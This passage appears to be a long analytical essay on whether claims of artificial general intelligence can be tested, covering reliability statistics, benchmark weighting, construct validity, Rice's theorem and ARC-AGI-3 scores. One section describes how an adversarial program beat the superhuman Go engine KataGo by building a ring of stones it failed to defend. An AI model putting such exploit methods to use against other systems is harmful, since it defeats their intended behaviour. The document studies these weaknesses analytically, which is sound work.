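Some software has to be far more reliable than this. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers programs for uses such as aircraft control, which might be allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a program would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

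The two NASA researchers also examined some shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In the data they used, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because different programmers find the same cases hard.

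These results don't rule out every claim of high reliability. By Butler and Finelli's own arithmetic, testers would need about 16 months to check a system that receives only one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that testers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest."

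Modest reliability may be enough for AGI, because people don't work for a billion hours without a mistake either. If the standard is success on 90% of tasks, a system could meet it by succeeding on all of about 30 randomly chosen tasks, or on 190 of 200. Developers can also run many copies of a model at once, although someone still has to check each answer. The number of tests is therefore seldom the main obstacle. Defining the full set of tasks to sample from is much harder.

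### Averages and worst cases

The rule of three applies only to the set the testers sampled. If a company's customers all write in English, and a system correctly answers 300 of their emails chosen at random, the testers can't use that result to estimate how often it would fail on emails in Finnish. Calling a system "general" doesn't specify which set of tasks to sample, or how much each kind should count.

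An average score depends heavily on how much weight each benchmark gets. Even if we treat Astra's scores on ExploitBench, AutomationBench and GeneBench Pro as comparable, their weighted average can be anything from 37.1% to 100%.

Scoring a system only by its worst result avoids the need to choose weights. But *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) points out that adding a single maliciously chosen task can then determine the whole score. No person would do well under that rule. A compromise is to allow any weights that give no kind of task more than, say, 5% of the total. The lowest possible average is then the mean of a system's results on its twenty worst kinds of task. A system that did well on this measure would be good at a wide range of things under any reasonable weights, though people would still have to agree on what counts as one kind of task.

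The board game Go shows how far apart average and worst-case performance can be. By 2022, the best Go programs were much stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described a program that had learned to beat one of them, KataGo. In the attack, KataGo ends up with a group of stones connected in a ring, doesn't defend it in time, and loses it. This worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

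KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. After the developer added more examples, another new attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when that version searched more deeply. These win rates were lower than the original attack's, so the extra training helped but didn't remove the weakness.

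KataGo was superhuman against people who played Go in the ordinary way, and the attacks don't change that. But the claim "KataGo beats any human" was false, and even a huge number of ordinary games would probably not have revealed this, because ordinary opponents had no reason to build the ring.

Defenders of AGI claims can fairly reply that people have blind spots too. Magicians and con artists exploit them, and we don't conclude that their victims lack general intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single strange failure as decisive, but it is less convincing when the failure persists after the system has had many chances to learn from it. A human professional who lost to the ring once would probably watch for it in the next game.

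These results are a few years old, and Go programs are narrow. A benchmark that Google researchers released in November 2026 provides the best evidence of the gap between what current general models can do and what they do consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants.

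On Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model got credit for a group of question variants only if it answered every variant correctly on every try. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% by this stricter measure. Across all 18 models, the gap between how often a model succeeded at least once in four tries and how often it succeeded consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. About three quarters of the wrong answers were on visual perception.

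Arithmetic explains some of this drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 89% chance of getting four answers in a row right and a 61% chance of getting sixteen. People would make occasional mistakes too, so the model's consistency should be compared with theirs on the same questions.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to ordinary people. That's a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it selects questions that are unusually hard for AI, so the 85.8% figure also doesn't measure how reliable the best models are at easy tasks in general. By the rule of three, even a model that got all 136 groups right could still fail on about 2% of the groups one might make in the same way.

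### General and universal intelligence

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no system can learn every possible task, so defining general intelligence as the ability to learn anything doesn't avoid the need to choose which tasks count.

Suppose that every day is either sunny or rainy, and that a program uses the weather on three days to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day sequences. Each three-day history appears in two of them, followed once by sun and once by rain, so whatever the program predicts from that history is right in one sequence and wrong in the other. Every such program therefore gets exactly eight of the 16 sequences right, whether it always predicts sun or uses meteorology.

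More generally, if every possible relationship between inputs and outputs counts equally, all learning methods make the same average error on cases they haven't seen. A method can do better than the rest on some problems only by doing worse on others. But in the real world, some relationships are more likely than others. Sunny days tend to follow sunny days, and a program that assumes this will predict the weather better than one that doesn't.

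Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, used a similar idea against AGI in December 2025. He said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that human intelligence is highly specialized (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). People are bad at chess, he said, because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. He argued that they seem general to themselves because "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine" (Fast Company, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided*, 2025).

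Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in the problems it is learning to solve. But he argued that human brains and today's AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealized computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. In theory, such a system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

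LeCun called the disagreement largely semantic. According to Webull, a trading platform that carried a report of the exchange, he granted that the brain is a Turing machine in theory but said it is very inefficient at most problems. He added that it can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions (rules that assign an output to every input).

LeCun is right about the fraction, but it is an odd reason to deny that people are general, because nothing could be general by that standard. A complete list of answers for every combination of just 60 yes-or-no inputs would have more than a quintillion entries, and nearly all such lists have no pattern that would let anyone shorten them into a rule. No brain or computer could hold more than a tiny fraction of these lists, and no one would have any use for the rest.

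Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines isn't much better. A cheap laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, and it isn't intelligent. Being able to run any program is very different from being able to work out which one would solve a problem.

His distinction between general and universal still seems correct. LeCun and his co-authors later argued, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, that definitions of AGI limited to human abilities are by definition not general. But people often use "general" to mean "covering a wide range," as in "general hospital." The no-free-lunch theorems rule out success in every conceivable world, but not a system that can learn nearly everything people learn in this one. They do mean that anyone who claims a system is general has to say roughly what range it covers.

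### AGI relative to a range of tasks

Majumdar turns that requirement into a definition. He writes AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B) to mean that a system A is an AGI relative to T, μ, Π and B, shown here with an invented example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | The tasks | Everything office workers do at a computer |
| μ | The distribution, or how much each task counts | In proportion to the hours people spent on it in 2025 |
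| Π | The metric | A supervisor's rating from 0 to 1 |
| B | The budget | One hour and $5 per task, with a web browser |

The system then has to meet nine conditions. The most basic is breadth:

P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

P is the probability for a task drawn at random from μ, θ is the passing score, and δ is the share of tasks the system may fail. With θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the system must be rated at least 0.8 on tasks that make up at least 95% of work hours.

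The other eight conditions require the system to adapt to new tasks, benefit from experience on earlier ones, combine skills, cope with small changes, pursue goals on its own, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success accurately, and obey constraints. Some of these are questionable. The tool condition requires that tools raise the system's average score by a minimum amount, so a system that already did everything perfectly without them would not be an AGI. The constraint condition makes good behavior part of AGI, while most definitions treat safety as separate.

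Majumdar infers that "this system is an AGI" is undefined, not false, when nobody specifies the four items. This goes a little too far. "This car is reliable" also depends on the roads, the driver and the weather, but people understand it well enough because they assume normal conditions. His proof that the verdict depends on the distribution compares an extreme distribution whose only task is one the system does well with another whose only task is one it does badly. Neither is a reasonable test of generality. If a system met the conditions for every distribution that sensible people proposed, they could call it an AGI without choosing between them. But his point is a serious problem for a system with scores as uneven as Astra's, since sensible people could disagree about the verdict because they chose different weights.

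He also argues that a system can lose its status as an AGI after an "arbitrarily small" change in the distribution. Nearly every system fails at some task. If a share η of the total weight moves to that task from all the others, in proportion to their weights, the system will fail on at least a share η of the new distribution. If η is greater than δ, the system no longer meets the breadth condition.

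The proof is correct, but it requires η to be greater than δ. If the definition allows 5% failures, more than 5% of the total weight must move onto a task that the system fails, which is not an arbitrarily small change. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the system's actual failure rate, f, is already at the limit. A shift of size η can add at most η to f, so a system with f = 0.02 and δ = 0.05 still meets the breadth condition after any shift of up to 0.03.

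A shift that looks small can be very large by this measure, which counts how much weight has moved from some tasks to others. If somebody rewords every question slightly, a new task replaces every old one, so the distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum. We can't use Majumdar's result to predict whether the system would cope with the reworded questions. Benchmarks with close variants, such as Humanity's First Exam, can give us some idea.

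Another of his theorems states that no finite set of test results can decide whether a system is an AGI for every possible distribution. His proof compares a distribution on which the system meets the condition with a mixture in which it fails too often, and argues that a tester can't reliably tell them apart, but a tester usually can. A system that fails on more than 5% of tasks has less than a one in four million chance of passing 300 random tasks. Like every statistical test, this one can't reliably distinguish the two cases when the failure rate is extremely close to the limit.

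So if the four items are fixed and testers can sample from the distribution, they can check the breadth condition with a few hundred tasks. This is a rather encouraging consequence of a mostly negative paper. In practice, though, no one has a list of everything people do with their minds from which to draw a sample. For paid work, testers could choose workers and hours at random and record what the workers were doing, which would be expensive but possible. For everything else, such as raising a child or settling a quarrel, it's much less clear what to record or how to score it.

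The distribution also changes over time. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human life is non-ergodic, which means roughly that an average over many cases need not match what happens in a single case over time. In their example, a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round and eventually goes broke. They conclude that good results on past data guarantee nothing about the future, and that AGI is impossible because nobody can build an adequate model of human intelligence.

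Past results don't guarantee future performance, for machines or for people. A hospital hires a surgeon based on her training and past operations, even though medicine will change during her career. It is usually right to do so. To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would need to explain why people can adapt to change but machines never could. They say that no one can obtain the equations that describe a whole brain. That is probably true for now, but it isn't obvious that a machine would need those equations to learn new work.

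### What Rice's theorem rules out

So far, the checker has given a system tasks and counted its failures. Majumdar uses Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, to argue that no algorithm can instead examine a system's code and prove that it is an AGI.

The theorem concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. By this theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it is shorter than a hundred lines, which are easy to check.

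The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program is an AGI. Given a program G that is an AGI and any other program M, we can write a third program that runs M, throws away the result, and then does whatever G would do. If M finishes, the third program behaves like G, so it is an AGI. If M runs forever, the third program never starts behaving like G, so it isn't one. We could therefore find out whether M finishes by running the checker on the third program. Since no algorithm can do that for every M, the checker can't exist.

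The same proof works for other properties. (If a program that never produces any output has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.) *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) applies the theorem to the question of whether an AI agent always follows a given set of rules.

But Rice's theorem only rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. It is still possible to prove something about one program. For example, reading a program that prints the number 7 and stops is enough to prove that it isn't an AGI. Jilk states this limit, and adds that it is easy to show that an agent that never does anything follows the rules. He expects such proofs to be very hard for a generally intelligent agent, especially one that learns, though the theorem doesn't imply this. Developers would also need a new proof each time they changed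 the code.

Majumdar's use of Rice's theorem has a more specific problem. His definition includes a budget, but the theorem doesn't account for how long a program takes. If two programs give the same answers, one in a second and the other in a century, they are equivalent under the theorem, even though only the first could meet a one-hour limit.

The proof also fails if there is a time limit. Suppose an AGI must finish each task within an hour, and M takes two hours. The third program misses the deadline, so the checker correctly reports that it isn't an AGI, but this no longer means that M runs forever. Anyone can also find out what a program does in an hour by running it for an hour. Majumdar considers only agents that stay within the limit, and treats two as equivalent if they behave alike within it. This makes AGI a property of behavior, but Rice's theorem is about all programs, including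 those that never finish, and he excludes those.

For the breadth condition, his conclusion seems false as well as unproved. If every task has a fixed time limit and a computer can calculate the weights and scores, a checker could run the system on one task after another until the remaining tasks had too little total weight to change the verdict. It would fail to reach a verdict only if the system's failure rate exactly equaled the maximum allowed.

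But time limits don't always help. Suppose a claim covers every task on an endless numbered list, with more time allowed for tasks further down, and G can do them all with time to spare. Someone could write a program that, when given task number n, runs M for n steps, fails the task if M has finished by then, and otherwise does what G would do. This program can do every task only if M runs forever, so no algorithm can decide for all such programs whether they can do every task. A definition that allows some failures avoids this problem in nearly all cases, which is another reason to prefer "95% of this work" to "any task."

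A real AI system runs on a finite computer. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm could in principle decide whether one fixed, finite system has a given property, but he points out that the calculation might take hopelessly long. If a model can read 100,000 words at a time and knows 100,000 different words, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of full length. Dijkstra described the same obstacle on a far smaller scale. It doesn't depend on Rice's theorem and, for practical purposes, is much more serious than the theorem.

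He also argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that rewrites its own code will still be safe after the next change. Majumdar similarly argues that plans for self-improvement make no sense if they rely on a system certifying that it or its successor is an AGI, because no system can do this in general. But even if we accept the theorem, a system wouldn't need a method that works for every possible successor. It could consider only changes that it can prove things about, or test each successor and accept some risk of error, as developers do when they release a new model.

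### Who checks the checker

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on Rice's theorem. Whoever or whatever checks a proof or a program might make a mistake, so the checker has to be checked too, and so on. The chain has to stop somewhere, usually with a human whose reasoning nobody can fully verify. Yampolskiy concludes that no one can be 100% certain that a proof is correct or that an AI system will behave as intended.

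This argument against certainty is hard to fault, but it applies equally to everything, including the claim that Astra is not an AGI and the proof that there are infinitely many primes. Yampolskiy admits that it applies to his own paper, which he says is not guaranteed to be correct "but probably is." He also suggests that more capable systems are harder to verify, which would make AGI claims especially hard to prove. The regress doesn't show this, because it is just as long for a pocket calculator as for an AGI.

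Yampolskiy accepts that more checking can give us "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for." None of the standards of proof described earlier requires certainty, so a court, a panel or a safety team could accept a claim about AGI even if his argument is correct. They would have more reason to worry about whether the checks are independent, because AI models trained on the same data may well overlook the same mistakes, much as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs often failed on the same inputs.

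## From a test score to an ability

Testing a system on a random sample of tasks can show how often it succeeds. People who call a system generally intelligent are usually also claiming that some ability produced these scores and will produce more like them. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so they have to infer it from the scores.

### Affirming the consequent

People often reason that a system with general ability would get a high score on a certain test, so a system that gets a high score must have general ability. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, objects that this is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, arguing from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A." He points out that we can't tell who took cookies just from the fact that they are missing. Likewise, a student who passes a test may know the subject or may have found the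 answer key.

Roitblat is right that a test score can't logically prove an ability, but the same is true of nearly every inference from evidence. Measles causes a rash, and a doctor who sees a rash can't deduce that the patient has measles. The rash is still evidence, so she considers what else could have caused it. Similarly, a score is evidence of an ability to the extent that the score would be less likely under other explanations. Roitblat accepts something close to this, since he wants researchers to design experiments that test whether a competence is general.

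Suppose that before a test, someone assigns a probability to each of three explanations of how a system might perform. The system then gets a high score, and later gets another on new questions that nobody could have leaked. After each result, the person multiplies each explanation's probability by the chance of that result under that explanation, then divides by the sum of the three products.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of first high score | Probability after | Chance of high score on new questions | Probability after both |
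|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Leaked answers, no general ability | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Almost 0 |

The first score nearly eliminates "neither," but general ability is still only one and a half times as probable as leaked answers, as it was before the test. Repeating the same test would not change that ratio, but the new questions do. The calculation covers only the explanations somebody thought of, so 0.96 is too high if the true one isn't among them.

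In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme rival explanation. In his example, programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour and store them all in a machine. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that began the same way and types its next line. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Roitblat cites Block to support the view that doing a task well doesn't establish general intelligence.

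Block needed only to show that a machine that looks up every reply is conceivable, and it is, but nobody could build one. If a conversation has 5,000 words, and about ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ conversations to store, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Lookup therefore can't explain how a real system gets through a long, unscripted conversation, though it could easily explain a high score on 500 published questions, whose answers fit on a few pages. The more plausible rival explanations for the conversation involve something between looking up every reply and understanding what is said.

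### Leaks, shortcuts and narrow training

Researchers can seldom show that a model was trained on leaked answers, because developers rarely publish their training data. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, on one of the foundation's earlier sets of puzzles, which consist of grids of numbers that each stand for a color. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colors nor the name of the test. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation describes this as a strong sign that the training data contained many such puzzles. The model's knowledge of the colors doesn't show that the data also contained the answers to the private puzzles.

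A developer can train a model for a private test without seeing its answers. The developer has the model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them and check the solutions, then trains it on the successful attempts, repeating this millions of times. A private puzzle will then closely resemble something in the training data. The foundation believes that this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. We don't infer much about a person's other mental abilities from their skill at crosswords if they have done ten thousand of them, and the same caution applies to a model trained this way.

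A system can also pass a test by finding a shortcut. In one well-known kind of test, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the test-taker has to say who "they" are. If "feared" becomes "advocated," the answer changes from the councilmen to the demonstrators. The designers thought answering correctly required common sense. Roitblat points out that a program might succeed just because "feared" tends to occur near words like "councilmen."

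Sometimes the people who set up a task do the hard part themselves. In a Bongard problem, the solver has to say what distinguishes six drawings from six others, and the answer could be almost any visual idea. A programmer named Kharagorgiev simplified this to choosing which of two pictures belongs with a group, and first trained his program on a million images made from 24 basic shapes. The program did reasonably well, but Roitblat gives Kharagorgiev most of the credit for that.

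Roitblat extends this argument to all current models. People supply the training data, the design and the goal, and he thinks no model can be generally intelligent until it does this work itself. This seems too strict, since people get credit for their ideas even though evolution designed their brains and teachers chose their books. He also wrote that these models could not solve problems that require an insight and have no known answer. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentioned that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The model had no known solution to copy, but extensive training in mathematics might explain the result without any wider ability.

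A language model might predict the next word by reasoning, so word prediction doesn't rule out reasoning, though people often say it does. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that two explanations compete only if accepting one means rejecting the other. To predict the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is," a model has to do a small piece of logic or something that passes for it. Leaked answers are a rival explanation, because they would account for a high score even if the model could not reason at all.

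### Construct validity

Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as intelligence and anxiety, which they call constructs because nobody can observe them directly. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is said to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. On this view, a score supports an interesting conclusion only when combined with assumptions, which the person drawing the conclusion should state and defend. Scores on school arithmetic problems might be a valid basis for predicting performance on more school arithmetic but a poor one for conclusions about reasoning.

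*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often benchmark designers defend such assumptions. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
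| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered concepts that researchers define in conflicting ways, such as harmlessness. Because random sampling is rare, researchers can seldom use the rule of three or similar methods to generalize from these scores. Questions chosen for convenience can also mislead in less obvious ways. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not predict how a model will handle awkward ones. Bad design can also lower scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, and a model can get the format wrong even when the substance of its answer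 is right.

The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately well. Nearly half of the benchmarks it covered came with no evidence of validity. These may still be good tests, but their users would have to find the evidence themselves.

Even a careful designer can't rule out every rival description of what a test measures. Suppose a model does well on questions about legal texts that the tester supplies. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that this result fits both "general legal reasoning" and "answering questions about supplied legal texts." The two descriptions lead to the same predictions for every question on the test, but to different ones when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding the current law. Adding more questions of the same kind would not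 help to choose between them. The difference matters to customers. Some vendors advertised that the way they had built their legal research tools kept them free of hallucinations, or invented facts, but researchers who tested the tools found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

### When a model fails a reworded question

Skeptics often test for an ability by changing a question slightly. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor will suspect that the student has memorized the questions. Grzankowski and colleagues set out the corresponding argument about AI models, which they call the robustness strategy:

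1. A model with a certain ability should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
2. This model fails at one such task.
3. The ability is therefore no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

They accept that this reasoning can work but have four objections to how people use it. One is that a system can have an ability and still fail to show it. Language models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry," probably more because they receive text in chunks of several letters, such as "str," "aw" and "berry," than because they reason poorly.

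People fail in odd ways too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although it was Noah's ark. Some language models made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but some models gave that answer even to a version that said the mother had died. Psychologists don't conclude from the Moses question that people can't reason.

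The other two objections concern how to set up the test. First, a skeptic has to decide how different a new question must be from the training data before success counts, and people also rely heavily on questions they have seen before. Second, someone has to define the ability being tested. For example, a chess program has beliefs if belief requires only acting on information, but few machines do if it requires feeling uncomfortable when the evidence goes against them, as people usually do.

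These objections are good replies to anyone who treats one silly mistake as decisive, but they barely weaken the argument as stated, which concludes only that we should be less confident. Many of the excuses for a failure can also be tested. If the chunks cause the "strawberry" mistake, a model should count correctly when it receives the letters one at a time, and if it still miscounts, the excuse was wrong.

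Evidence that models lack an ability can also have more than one explanation. To build the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) took 100 grade-school word problems from a popular test and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Scores fell for the 25 models they tested, and they suggested that the models were not really reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of those models. Versions of the same problem tend to be easy or hard together, so 5,000 answers contain much less information than 5,000 unrelated ones would. After accounting for this, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models.

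Długosz and colleagues also noticed that the new versions contained larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had denied that this difference was significant, but once Długosz and colleagues accounted for it, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. In one small model, phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the calculation, which suggests that the problem was arithmetic. For two others, they found no better explanation than that the models were repeating patterns from their training data.

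A drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real, and small drops are hard to detect with only 100 original problems. The new study also did not examine the versions that Mirzadeh and colleagues made by adding irrelevant clauses. All 20 models are small and old by 2026 standards, so neither study provides much evidence about Astra. But Mirzadeh and colleagues drew a conclusion about language models in general, and the drop may have been noise for more than half of the retested models.

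### One ability behind many scores

A single test can't distinguish a general ability from a narrow one, but a pattern across many tests might. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that the tests draw on a shared general intelligence, which psychologists call *g*. Researchers usually look for *g* by finding the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much of the variance between test-takers as possible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people this component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance.

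If k tests all correlate with one another equally strongly, at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Four uncorrelated tests give a share of 25%, the minimum for a set of four, while four tests that correlate at 0.9 give about 92%. The share depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate, so comparing percentages from different studies requires care.

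Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, treated AI models as the test-takers and four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming as the tests. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. He links the decline to the arrival of models that work through a problem at length before answering, and suggests that AI systems are becoming more specialized.

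The 64% is weak evidence for this, and Krakauer himself says that four models are too few to confirm a change in structure. With four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random, and it will usually account for much more. The later models had also come close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks, and when scores are nearly the same, small chance differences determine their order and correlations fall. When Krakauer added the models to a pool one at a time, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

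A much larger 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac covered 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that its general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor "artificial general achievement," because the scores seemed to reflect learned knowledge more than the ability to reason about something new. The factor also correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters (the values set during training), so larger models tended to do better across the benchmarks.

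One explanation for such a pattern is that AI companies improve everything each year, as phone manufacturers do. Newer phones have better cameras, batteries and screens than older ones, so a statistician who tested a thousand phones would find a strong general factor, even though no single "phone ability" improves both the camera and the battery.

Zhu (2026) tested this explanation in *One Capability or Many?*, using a public leaderboard from July 2026. The main analysis covered 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, with scores on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. In an analysis with three factors, the strongest accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. Removing the trend over time lowered the share to 59.6%, but the true drop could be anything from nothing to 33 percentage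 points, so the size of the trend's effect is uncertain. In Krakauer's data, removing the trend lowered the share on a set of five benchmarks from 90% to 77%. Both results suggest that something besides progress over time connects the scores.

Zhu also tested whether the four benchmarks of paid work measure anything the other benchmarks don't. They did not form a separate factor, but three factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark of paid work better than one overall average did, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. This advantage also appeared on benchmarks that don't involve paid work, and it reversed under another family of prediction methods. Zhu set the hypotheses in advance and reported the two that failed, which makes the small positive result easier to believe.

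A general factor lets people predict one test score from another. It can't show that a system is an AGI, because it describes how models differ, not how good any of them is. Models that are all bad at everything could still have a strong general factor. If every model scored 100% on every test, there would be no differences to explain, and the factor would disappear.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 was designed to prevent most of these problems. The player gets no instructions, only a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. They can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowing that green usually means "go" doesn't help. The benchmark follows Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning. Each game has several levels, and in the later ones the player has to combine what they learned earlier.

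The ARC Prize Foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. It made the private games harder than the public ones and unlike them, to limit what a developer could gain by training on imitations. It also set out to reject any level that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. An AI that matches the baseline is therefore doing better than the average person who tried.

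The score for a level depends on the square of the AI's efficiency:

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the AI took)²

The reward for beating the baseline has a low cap. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games. A score of 62.7% could mean that an AI finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it finished only some levels but did them efficiently. The second is more likely, because ARC Prize found that once leading models have worked out a game's rules, they usually play about as efficiently as people.

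When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. In September, ARC Prize tested Astra on 55 of the private games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other uses OpenAI's features to also keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets long.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
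|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Astra's 99.9% is the best of six results, but the worst result with the adapter was 96.7%, so choosing the best made little difference. At the maximum setting with the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

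Other companies soon caught up. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, with one score per model and no mention of the harness. Some cheaper models still do very poorly. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the static puzzles of the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, but 5.8% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, so whatever it learned about the puzzles apparently didn't help it much with the games.

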